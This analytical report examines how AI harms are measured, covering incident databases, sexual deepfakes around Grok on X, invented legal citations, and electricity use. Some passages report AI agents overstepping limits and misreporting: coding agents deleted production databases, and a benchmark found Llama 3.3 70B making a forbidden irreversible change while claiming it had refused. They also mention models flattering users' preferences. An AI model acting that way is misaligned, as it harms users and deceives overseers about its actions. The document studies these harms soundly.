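Allmendinger and colleagues removed many of these problems by applying one definition throughout. They combined the two records with AIAAIC, a hand-edited repository, then discarded OECD entries without actual harm and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD alone. At its recent rate of additions, the OECD monitor would have held about 17,000 entries by the end of that period. Between a third and a half of those remained, allowing for entries that merged with cases in the other databases.

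The number of incidents at registered companies, 1,901 in total, also grew much more slowly than the headline counts. It rose from about 50 a quarter in 2021 to about 95 a quarter in the first half of 2026, or roughly 14% a year. This sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and scammers whose software nobody could identify, so it misses some areas where harm has probably grown fastest. But if better AI were making every kind of system more harmful, incidents would probably have grown faster at companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, which journalists watch closely.

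### One entry, whatever the size

None of the headline totals weights incidents by severity. The OECD monitor counts one incident each for an AI-generated photo that started dating rumours about two South Korean actors, an attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations and compromised 125,000 documents, and a plan by the software company SAP to lay off at least 10,000 employees.

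A single entry can cover many events. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) covers a whole year in which the volume of deepfakes reportedly grew by nearly 900%. Another entry covers more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea. If news outlets had reported those breaches separately, they could have outnumbered three months of the monitor's other incidents. A count of entries is at best an estimate of the number of harmful events. It does not measure their average severity, so it could fall in a year when people lost far more money, or rise because of a craze for fake celebrity photos.

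The OECD uses a language model to assign a severity to each event. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and his colleagues have built a similar tool that sorts incidents in the AI Incident Database by type of harm and severity, but they have not yet fully validated it.

### Changes in the mix

Booth used that tool to compare kinds of harm. Reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, roughly doubling each year. Reports of people harmed by their own conversations with chatbots, including cases of delusion, also rose. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Before 2023, the most common systems in the database were driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation, but deepfake video has since overtaken all three combined.

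In Atherton's batch from early 2026, scams were the largest of eleven groups, followed by political misinformation with 16 entries and misuse of private data or people's likenesses with 12. He also noticed more failures by agents doing ordinary work. A coding agent deleted a training company's production database and its backups, and another erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache. Only seven entries described such failures, but hardly anyone had given an AI system that kind of access three years earlier.

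The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. Because total coverage grew, a theme's share can fall while its number of stories rises. For example, a theme that fell from 10% of the 2022 monthly average to 5% of the 2025 average would still have grown from 9 stories a month to 16.

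The study of registered companies shows a different mix of incidents because it leaves out most scammers. Allmendinger and colleagues classify 796 of the 1,901 incidents as system failures, in which a system broke down, made an error or came under attack. These averaged 23 a year from 2016 to 2019 and more than 140 a year since the start of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content aimed at social groups rose much less, from about 18 a year before 2024 to about 23 since. Disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power together rose from about 12 a year to about 26. Booth found a decline in discrimination for 2025, but these counts show no long-term fall. System failures may have risen partly because many more products now contain AI.

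### Evidence of a link with capability

An individual incident can show that a harm is possible, and sometimes that it depends on a new capability. For example, an agent with access to a company's systems can mistakenly delete a production database, which a 2022 chatbot that could only write replies could not have done. One well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen, and growth in the total number of reported incidents doesn't add to that proof.

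How much harm increases with capability is hard to estimate from incident counts, because capability, use, press attention and the effort put into collecting reports have all risen together since 2022. With only a few yearly totals, almost any division of the growth among these causes fits the data equally well.

The total also mixes harms that decrease as AI becomes more capable with harms that increase. Booth points out that some incidents happen because a system isn't good enough, such as a driverless car that fails to detect a cyclist, while others happen because it has become good, such as a convincing fake video. A rise in the total could hide a large improvement in the first kind and a large deterioration in the second.

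To separate these effects, researchers would need to track one kind of harm in a particular system before and after a change, such as an upgrade or a new safeguard, and know how much people used the system in each period. Developers already have the usage figures, and their monitoring catches some misuse that journalists never hear about.

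## Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is an AI-made image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without that person's consent. In the winter of 2025–26, the chatbot Grok posted its pictures publicly on the social network X, so outsiders could count them as the company first opened up the image feature and then restricted it. This episode allows something close to a before-and-after comparison, which incident counts can't offer.

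### From celebrities to classmates

People forged sexual pictures in the darkroom and later with image-editing software, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recount in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. Around 2017, hobbyists began using neural networks to put one person's face on another's body in videos. This took technical skill, a powerful graphics card, hours or days of computing and a large collection of pictures of the victim. The need for pictures largely determined who became a victim, because actresses and singers had thousands online and most private people didn't.

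By 2026, "nudification" apps could turn a single clothed photo from a social media account into a realistic fake nude within seconds, according to Newswav's *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026). The user needed no skill, and the service was free on X in early January.

Most targets are now private people, at least on the anonymous message board that *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines, where about 75% of requests were for images of people who weren't celebrities. Other users fulfilled 22% of these 12,615 requests. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used a commercial app in 2023 to make fake nudes of girls at their school and shared them in group chats.

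The app used in Almendralejo was good enough to do serious harm three years ago, so further progress in the most advanced models adds little to this kind of abuse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones, but for the same reason, this hardly limits the abuse.

### Counting the images

The most consistent yearly figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. It has monitored AI-made material since early 2023. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*). The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives separate figures for video, and Jacques' *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (2026)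 gives slightly revised ones.

| AI-made material that the IWF identified | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 |

The 2024 total is calculated from the 14% increase, and the still images are the total minus the videos. If the two years' figures are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose 265-fold. The rise in videos is the only part of the record where better models probably mattered a great deal, because realistic AI video was hard to make before 2025. The IWF also put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos.

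Neither 14% nor 265-fold is a good estimate of how fast the harm is growing. The IWF can count only what its analysts find or members of the public report, so one large collection can add thousands of images to a year's total, and privately shared material is mostly missing. As AI images become harder to tell from photographs, analysts may also record some of them as real. The IWF confirmed 63,682 criminal videos of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, so AI videos were about 5% of the total.

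Image counts also don't show how many victims there are, since one child can appear in hundreds of pictures. Surveys can reach victims who never report what happened, but they miss anyone who doesn't know an image of them exists.

Figures for adults are weaker still. Newswav puts worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million, but downloads don't measure how many people used the apps or how many images they made. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* cites a European Parliament figure that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women, but this doesn't measure the number of victims.

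### Grok and X

Users on X could reply to a photo and ask Grok's account to change it, and the account would post the result publicly. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Grok could already undress women in photos in May 2025. On 29 December, X introduced a feature that made it easy to alter photos of real people. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owned X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

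Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, each estimated how many of the images were sexual.

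| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | random sample of 20,000 |
| People included | women | women, men and children |
| Sexualised share | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The totals differ partly because the CCDH included men and children and counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, since the CCDH's 65% comes from 20,000 random images and is accurate to within about one percentage point. Both teams used AI models to classify the pictures, which can't establish whether the person was real or had consented, so some of the images may show invented people or users who wanted pictures of themselves.

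The CCDH also estimated that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this on 101 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. Musk has been in a legal dispute with the CCDH since 2023, but the newspaper's separate analysis also found well over a million sexualised images.

In the harm equation, N is the number of images Grok posted and p is the share that were sexualised. N rose 14-fold from one nine-day period to the next. The Times didn't estimate p for the earlier period, but if it was 20%, the number of sexualised images of women rose from about 62,000 to 1.8 million, or 29-fold. An easy feature, free access, a huge audience and the owner's promotion explain this rise much better than an improved model does, because Grok had already been able to make such images for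 at least seven months.

The average severity, s, was probably lower than on sites dedicated to deepfake pornography, since many of the edits put women in bikinis rather than showing them naked. But the volume was unprecedented. One of the largest of those sites hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the CCDH's average of 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made more than 43,000 images in under four hours.

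X then reversed part of its decision. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's X account to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images, according to the Times. The following week it announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then refused most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Counts of public posts can't include those images, so some of the fall on X may be due to users moving to the app and website.

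Regulators were much slower. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by late January, and Ireland's data protection authority later began its own. In October, Ofcom, the British media regulator, was still preparing to decide whether X had broken the law, though it disclosed new restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. The article also cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images of people even after users said the subjects hadn't consented.

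The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open on 3 December. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X may well have made its January changes in response to the investigations, but it made them long before any regulator reached a decision.

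### Control points in 1,331 child-related incidents

X could stop most of the public images because it controlled both the model that made them and the platform where people shared them. To find out where others could intervene, Jiao and colleagues classified 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered someone under 18. The largest group, 447 incidents, involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children.

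They gave each incident one main cause. Of these, 779 came from the way organisations deployed or governed a system, 297 from misuse, 196 from technical failures of the model and 59 from poor handling of data. They attributed only 100 of the 447 sexual cases to malicious use. In 138, the main cause was a system that violated the norms of its setting, such as expectations about age or consent, and in 78 it was a failure to follow rules. They conclude that controls aimed only at misuse would miss most of these cases.

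That conclusion needs some caution. Two people coded the incidents separately, and their agreement about causes on a test sample was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want more than 0.8. They disagreed most when separating broken norms from broken rules and improper use from malicious use, and the figures of 138, 78 and 100 depend on those distinctions. Most of the incidents also come from the OECD's monitor, which depends on press coverage.

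Safeguards in models can still be useful despite the low number of model failures. A nudification app that produces a fake nude has worked as its maker intended, so the coding scheme doesn't count it as a technical failure. But in their analysis of the Almendralejo case, Jiao and colleagues treat limits on what the app will generate as the decisive control. Age checks or user warnings couldn't have protected the girls, because they never used the app.

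In two other cases, different safeguards mattered most. A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A filter on each reply could have missed the danger, because no single reply needed to break a rule. The developer would have had to monitor the whole relationship. At a school near Baltimore, armed police handcuffed a pupil after a detection system misidentified a bag of crisps as a gun. A person checking the alarm first could have prevented the handcuffing, even with the same faulty model.

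### Why one company's safeguard isn't enough

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every request, block the result and close the user's account. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this and can't recall the copies. Users can also remove any built-in safeguards.

Suppose that one company's system produces a share w of all harmful images. If the company blocks them completely but a fraction d of the blocked images get made with other tools, the total falls by a share of

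w × (1 − d)

For public images on X in January, w was close to 1. Many users were joining a craze and probably wouldn't have searched for another tool, so d was probably low and a restriction could remove most of the harm.

However, a safeguard on Grok would probably do little to stop dedicated users. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analyses 282,154 posts from an anonymous message board and finds that 75% of requests for resources were for tools to generate images independently. Grok accounted for about 13% of the mentions of models. If Grok also generated 13% of the board's images, and users made half of the blocked images with other tools, a perfect safeguard on Grok would reduce the board's total by only 6.5%. Mentions are a rough proxy for images, but the effect would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

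Sites that host and distribute models can still make independent generation harder. In May 2025, a large model-sharing site banned content that depicts real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 404 Media report that called the ban a major blow to the makers of non-consensual images.

### Removal duties and criminal law

Activity nevertheless grew on the three forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed from November 2024 to September 2025. They were studying the effects of two other events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them promptly on request. A week later one of the largest deepfake sites closed after a service provider cut it off.

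To estimate what would have happened without these events, they used a synthetic control. For each forum, they combined activity in other pornographic categories to match activity in the deepfake category before the events, then used that combination to predict deepfake activity afterwards. Actual activity stayed at or above the prediction on all three forums, with lasting increases in new posts or requests. They found no evidence that the forums were taking images down.

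This is good evidence that neither the bill nor the closure deterred these users. It is weaker evidence that total activity didn't fall, because the study measured three surviving forums and not the activity lost when the other site closed. On one forum, the rise began before either event. AI tools were improving throughout, which would increase deepfakes but not most other pornography, so some of the apparent migration may be ordinary growth.

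The study also came too early to test the duty to remove images, because platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. Removal can limit how many people see an image, but it happens only after the image has appeared and can be slow. Engadget reports that on 15 January, a week after X's first restriction, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online.

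Criminal law probably deters some people more than others. A pupil who sends a fake nude to classmates is easy to identify, while someone on an anonymous forum may reasonably expect never to be prosecuted. The forum study covers only anonymous users, so its result doesn't prove that criminal penalties fail to deter pupils.

### The EU ban

The European Union's ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 as part of its AI Act, applies at an earlier stage than removal. It covers child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. Companies may not sell or offer systems designed to make such content, or systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The rule about reasonable measures matters most for products like Grok, which have many legitimate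 uses. The ban also applies to people who use a system to make such content.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps in their stores, search results and social networks. These services are a sensible place to start because casual users find apps through them, and making an app harder to find can reduce N even if it still exists. Pressure on these services will do less to stop people who already have an open-weight model on their computers.

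NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. But the result fits Vergnolle's concern that Europe is adding rules when it could enforce those it has. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had argued that existing law already addressed much of the problem. The new ban adds a duty to prevent the images from being made, but companies have little reason to spend money on that until a regulator fines someone.

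## False citations in court filings

Nobody wants a chatbot to invent court cases, whereas people make sexual deepfakes on purpose, so if better models fix any harm by themselves, they should fix false citations. These are also easy to verify, because a case either exists or doesn't, and judges have described them in written decisions since 2023.

### Why language models invent cases

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A model writes by choosing likely next words, and a false sentence can be just as likely as a true one. The commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes hallucinations as errors from probabilistic systems that neither understand accuracy nor intend to deceive. Legal citations are especially easy to invent. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted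 legal briefs* (2026) that they always follow the same format, so a model can fill in the template. No lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers have to look up a citation to tell whether it is fake.

That doesn't explain why models so rarely admit that they don't know. OpenAI's explanation, which the blog post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* quotes, is that standard training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, a guess with probability q of being right scores on average

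q − c(1 − q)

Guessing raises a model's score on average only when q, its chance of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model must be more than 75% likely to be right. Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations by changing how they score answers, as well as by training models that know more or connecting them to a search engine.

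### Recorded cases since 2023

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for not correcting the record promptly. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping at the time that the story would teach lawyers not to repeat the mistake.

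Charlotin began compiling a database of cases involving false citations in court filings in April 2025, and its total has since grown about 20-fold. The figures below come from Willison, freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing* and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database | Approximate doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
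| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| January 2026 | about 700 | 3 months |
| June 2026 | 1,633 | 4 months |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 10 months |

New cases per quarter show the slowdown more clearly than a running total, which can't fall. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown largely to better models and tools. He also thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

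Some of the decline may disappear as he adds more cases. The 2026 figures sum to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only about 700 cases in January, so roughly a quarter of those 944 seem to have been added late. Late additions would have to bring 59 more cases to the third quarter than to the second to cancel the fall between them, which is possible, but cancelling the whole fall since the first quarter would take more. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200 cases, but it also has the most cases still to find.

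Even so, the slowdown probably means that at least one forecast is too high. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. It cites LawDistrict's projection of 1,200 to 1,300 cases by the end of the year, apparently for the United States. If the American share of cases has stayed the same since June, the United States had only about 890 by late November.

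People without a lawyer filed 60% of the American cases. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, blames the cost of legal representation, which leaves many people relying on free or cheap AI tools. Of the 3,609 errors that LawDistrict reviewed, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

Courts have responded very unevenly, with anything from a warning to suspension. Known fines and other monetary sanctions total more than $1.15 million. A court in Western Australia dismissed an appeal by an unrepresented man who had cited fictitious authorities, but imposed no penalty. A court in Maine dismissed another unrepresented litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay costs.

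### Cases the database misses

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court discusses the use of AI and, with some exceptions, finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), the collection leaves out many cases because some hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts that don't publish them where researchers can easily search.

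Coverage outside the United States is probably even less complete. The database had 59 British cases in June, while barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October. Lee's total is four months newer and includes suspected cases, so the difference between the two isn't exactly the number of cases Charlotin missed.

Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, and opponents can now check citations with free software. If the remaining errors are subtler, judges will record a smaller share of them, and the number of recorded errors will fall faster than the actual number. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, which a judge may never mention. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*,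 reports the same fall in cases and a warning that AI's risks in litigation now extend beyond hallucinations.

The database also can't show directly whether newer models cause fewer cases, because most entries don't identify the model, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). New court rules or fear of sanctions could also have reduced the count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist.

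Falling AI use is unlikely to explain the drop in recorded cases, though. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers and litigants used AI at least as much in the third quarter as in the first, recorded cases per use fell by at least 19%.

### Error rates on tests

Tests that name the model give better evidence of improvement. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, without web search, GPT-5 nano, a small model, hallucinated 85% of the time, GPT-5 72% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 54%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, hallucinated about 60% of the time without search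 and 30% with it.

HalluHard separates citations to sources that don't exist from false claims about real sources. On the research questions, web search cut the rate of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the rate of false claims about real sources was still 29.5%, down from 83.9%. A search engine can easily confirm that a source exists, but the model still has to represent it correctly.

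Legal research tools have a similar weakness, although they search real documents before answering. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading products. These rates can't be compared directly with Opus 4.5's 30%, because the two tests used different questions and definitions of an error.

Newer models may have almost stopped inventing references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on an analysis that retested 50 published quirks of language models. The analysts gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after someone described them. Three had become stronger, including a tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. The analysis appeared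 in a blog post without peer review, and developers could have trained their models on these well-known prompts. It is therefore better evidence that companies fix well-known errors than that models stop making errors nobody has described.

Progress hasn't been steady either. Some models, now old themselves, made more of a particular error than their predecessors. Graffius, a blogger repeating OpenAI's figures, gives error rates of 33% to 51% for the reasoning model o3 on two tests of factual recall, against about 16% for the older o1. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) describes a study of almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific papers. Summaries by the 2023 models GPT-4 and Llama 2 were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to overgeneralise conclusions. The figure was 9 times for GPT-4o and 39 times for Llama 3.3, both released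 in 2024. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

UX Tigers fitted a straight line to the hallucination rates of 72 models on one summarising test. The line fell by three percentage points a year and would reach zero in February 2027. A forecast like this can't be applied to hallucinations in general, because the rates on HalluHard show that a model can be nearly perfect at summarising a page it is given and still fail on hard questions.

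### More errors in total

In this invented example, people ask AI more legal questions each year while the models improve, and the total number of errors rises and then falls.

| | Questions | Answers with a false citation | False citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 20% | 200,000 |
| Year 2 | 5 million | 10% | 500,000 |
| Year 3 | 8 million | 4% | 320,000 |

In the second year the error rate halves, but use grows fivefold, so total errors rise 2.5-fold. In the third year use grows by only 60%, and the error rate falls enough to bring the total down. Court cases also rose and then fell, and slower growth in use could be part of the reason. With 96% of summer associates already using AI, few are left to start, although those who use it can still use it more.

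Fabricated references in scientific papers were still increasing early this year. An audit in *The Lancet*, which The Decoder summarises in *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. It found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a 14-fold rise. If models had become half as likely to invent a reference over that time, the same rise would have required about 28 times as many unchecked AI references per paper. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days to publish, so the newest ones reflect the models of 2025. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, may also account for part of the rise.

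The problem's growth is much more certain than its size. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, while *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates 146,932 for 2025 alone from a similar number of papers. Yin's sample includes preprints, which authors post before peer review, but the gap is so large that differences in method probably contribute to it too.

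### Whether people check less

Someone who checks every citation can use an unreliable model safely. If e is the share of citations that a model gets wrong and k is the share of those errors that the user catches, the share that reaches the court is

e × (1 − k)

If a model gets 20% of citations wrong and its user catches 95% of the errors, 1% of the citations reach the court wrong. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, but the user comes to trust it and catches only 40% of the errors, that share rises to 1.2%, even though the model makes a tenth as many errors.

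In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, believed the result was accurate and filed it without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the drop in hallucinations doesn't reassure him. He compares hallucinations to an iceberg mostly under water.

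However, the lawyers in *Mata* didn't check either, even though chatbots made far more errors then. AFP's report in The Straits Times mentions time pressure and ignorance of the technology's limits, which can both stop people from checking no matter how often a model is wrong. A Yale study that Axios describes also found less over-reliance than one might fear. First-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI drafts that often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, and the quality of their notes generally didn't drop. But 21% of them thought the tool might make it harder to learn to write good notes.

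The fall in court cases is also evidence that lawyers' trust in AI has not had a large effect so far, at least on errors that courts notice. If lawyers' checking had declined faster than models improved, the number of cases should have kept rising. However, judges and opposing lawyers could become complacent too, which would lower the number of cases without reducing the errors. A proper test would give lawyers drafts with different, known error rates and measure how many errors they caught.

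### Damage by agents and unsafe advice

An agent may mistakenly change a company's records before anyone can check its work. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change. A program compared the database before and after each run and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. The comparison showed that Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused.

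The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. The models in the middle of the capability ranking caused damage on two or three tasks each, and the four most capable, including Claude Opus 4.6, on only one each. Khurdi cautions that the models also differ in family and training, so the result doesn't prove that capability reduced the damage. The ranking is also approximate. He designed the tasks to provoke damage, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

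Errors take more testing to find as they become rarer. Opus 4.6 damaged the database in 5 of 32 runs (16%) on its one bad task, so a company that tested it once would have an 84% chance of missing the problem. It would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) found much less improvement in a test of advice. The researchers wrote 400 messages from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solution, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. The messages only hint at these limits. An AI judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the person could follow the advice and whether doing so would be safe. On a sample of answers, its scores agreed well with those of people from the regions concerned.

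| Models compared | Advice the person can follow | Safety of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.92 and 3.63 | 2.95 and 2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 and 3.63 | 2.80 and 2.91 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.75 and 4.17 | 2.59 and 3.08 |

In the Claude and Gemini families, the stronger model gave much more practical advice, but it was hardly any safer. GPT-6.1 Sol improved more, mostly because its advice was less likely to lead to injury, arrest or death. It improved much less on social harm, such as punishment by the person's family or employer. Stronger models also sounded more caring, and their tone improved faster than their safety, which could encourage people to trust bad advice.

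The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with large early gains in safety followed by much smaller ones. Khurdi mainly contrasts a very small model with frontier models, while Iranmanesh and colleagues emphasise differences between models that are already strong. Across Iranmanesh and colleagues' 15 models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.95 between overall performance and safety. The four weakest models average about 2.0 for safety and the others about 2.8. Khurdi's results also flatten at the top, where the four most capable models all have one damaging task.

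They also test different kinds of mistake. Khurdi counts the tasks on which a model broke a limit at least once, which software can detect. The advice test scores how dangerous an answer would be for someone whose limits the model has to infer. That is harder to check automatically, and so harder to train for. More detailed advice can also contain more steps that could go wrong. Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest that a thin, generic answer may avoid recommending dangerous actions, although the weakest models still scored worst on safety. If errors that are easy to check disappear first, invented cases should make up a shrinking share of the errors in Charlotin's database, and misdescriptions of real cases a growing share.

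## Electricity use

Making AI more accurate won't reduce its electricity use, because an accurate answer uses as much electricity as an invented one. Global figures for this use are estimates, since companies seldom disclose how much of their electricity goes to AI. Electricity should still be easier to measure than errors or abuse, because every data centre has a meter.

### AI's share of data-centre electricity

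The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates data centres' electricity consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and the power those servers draw. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) puts the total at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Consumption grew by 17%, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

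Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which contain large numbers of specialised AI chips, grew by about 50% from 2024 to 2025. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives their 2025 consumption as 155 TWh. The 2024 split in the table is calculated from that figure and the growth rate.

| Electricity use in TWh | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 103 | 155 | 465 |
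| Other data centres | about 312 | 330 | 485 |
| All data centres | 415 | 485 | 950 |

AI-focused centres accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in 2025, but two-thirds of the electricity still went to other data centres, which run services such as streaming, banking and maps. All data centres together used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and Ritchie estimates AI's share at 0.5%. The boundary between the two types isn't sharp. The 155 TWh also covers training, and probably much non-generative AI, such as systems that rank posts on social media.

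At 50% a year, consumption doubles every 20 months, whereas the IEA's projection implies a doubling about every three years. If AI-focused centres kept up their 2025 pace, they would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects for all data centres. Spencer and Singh expect slower growth because suppliers can't keep up. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a shortage of memory chips for AI could last until at least late 2027. The IEA's four scenarios differ little for 2030, because these limits apply to all of them, but they diverge widely afterwards.

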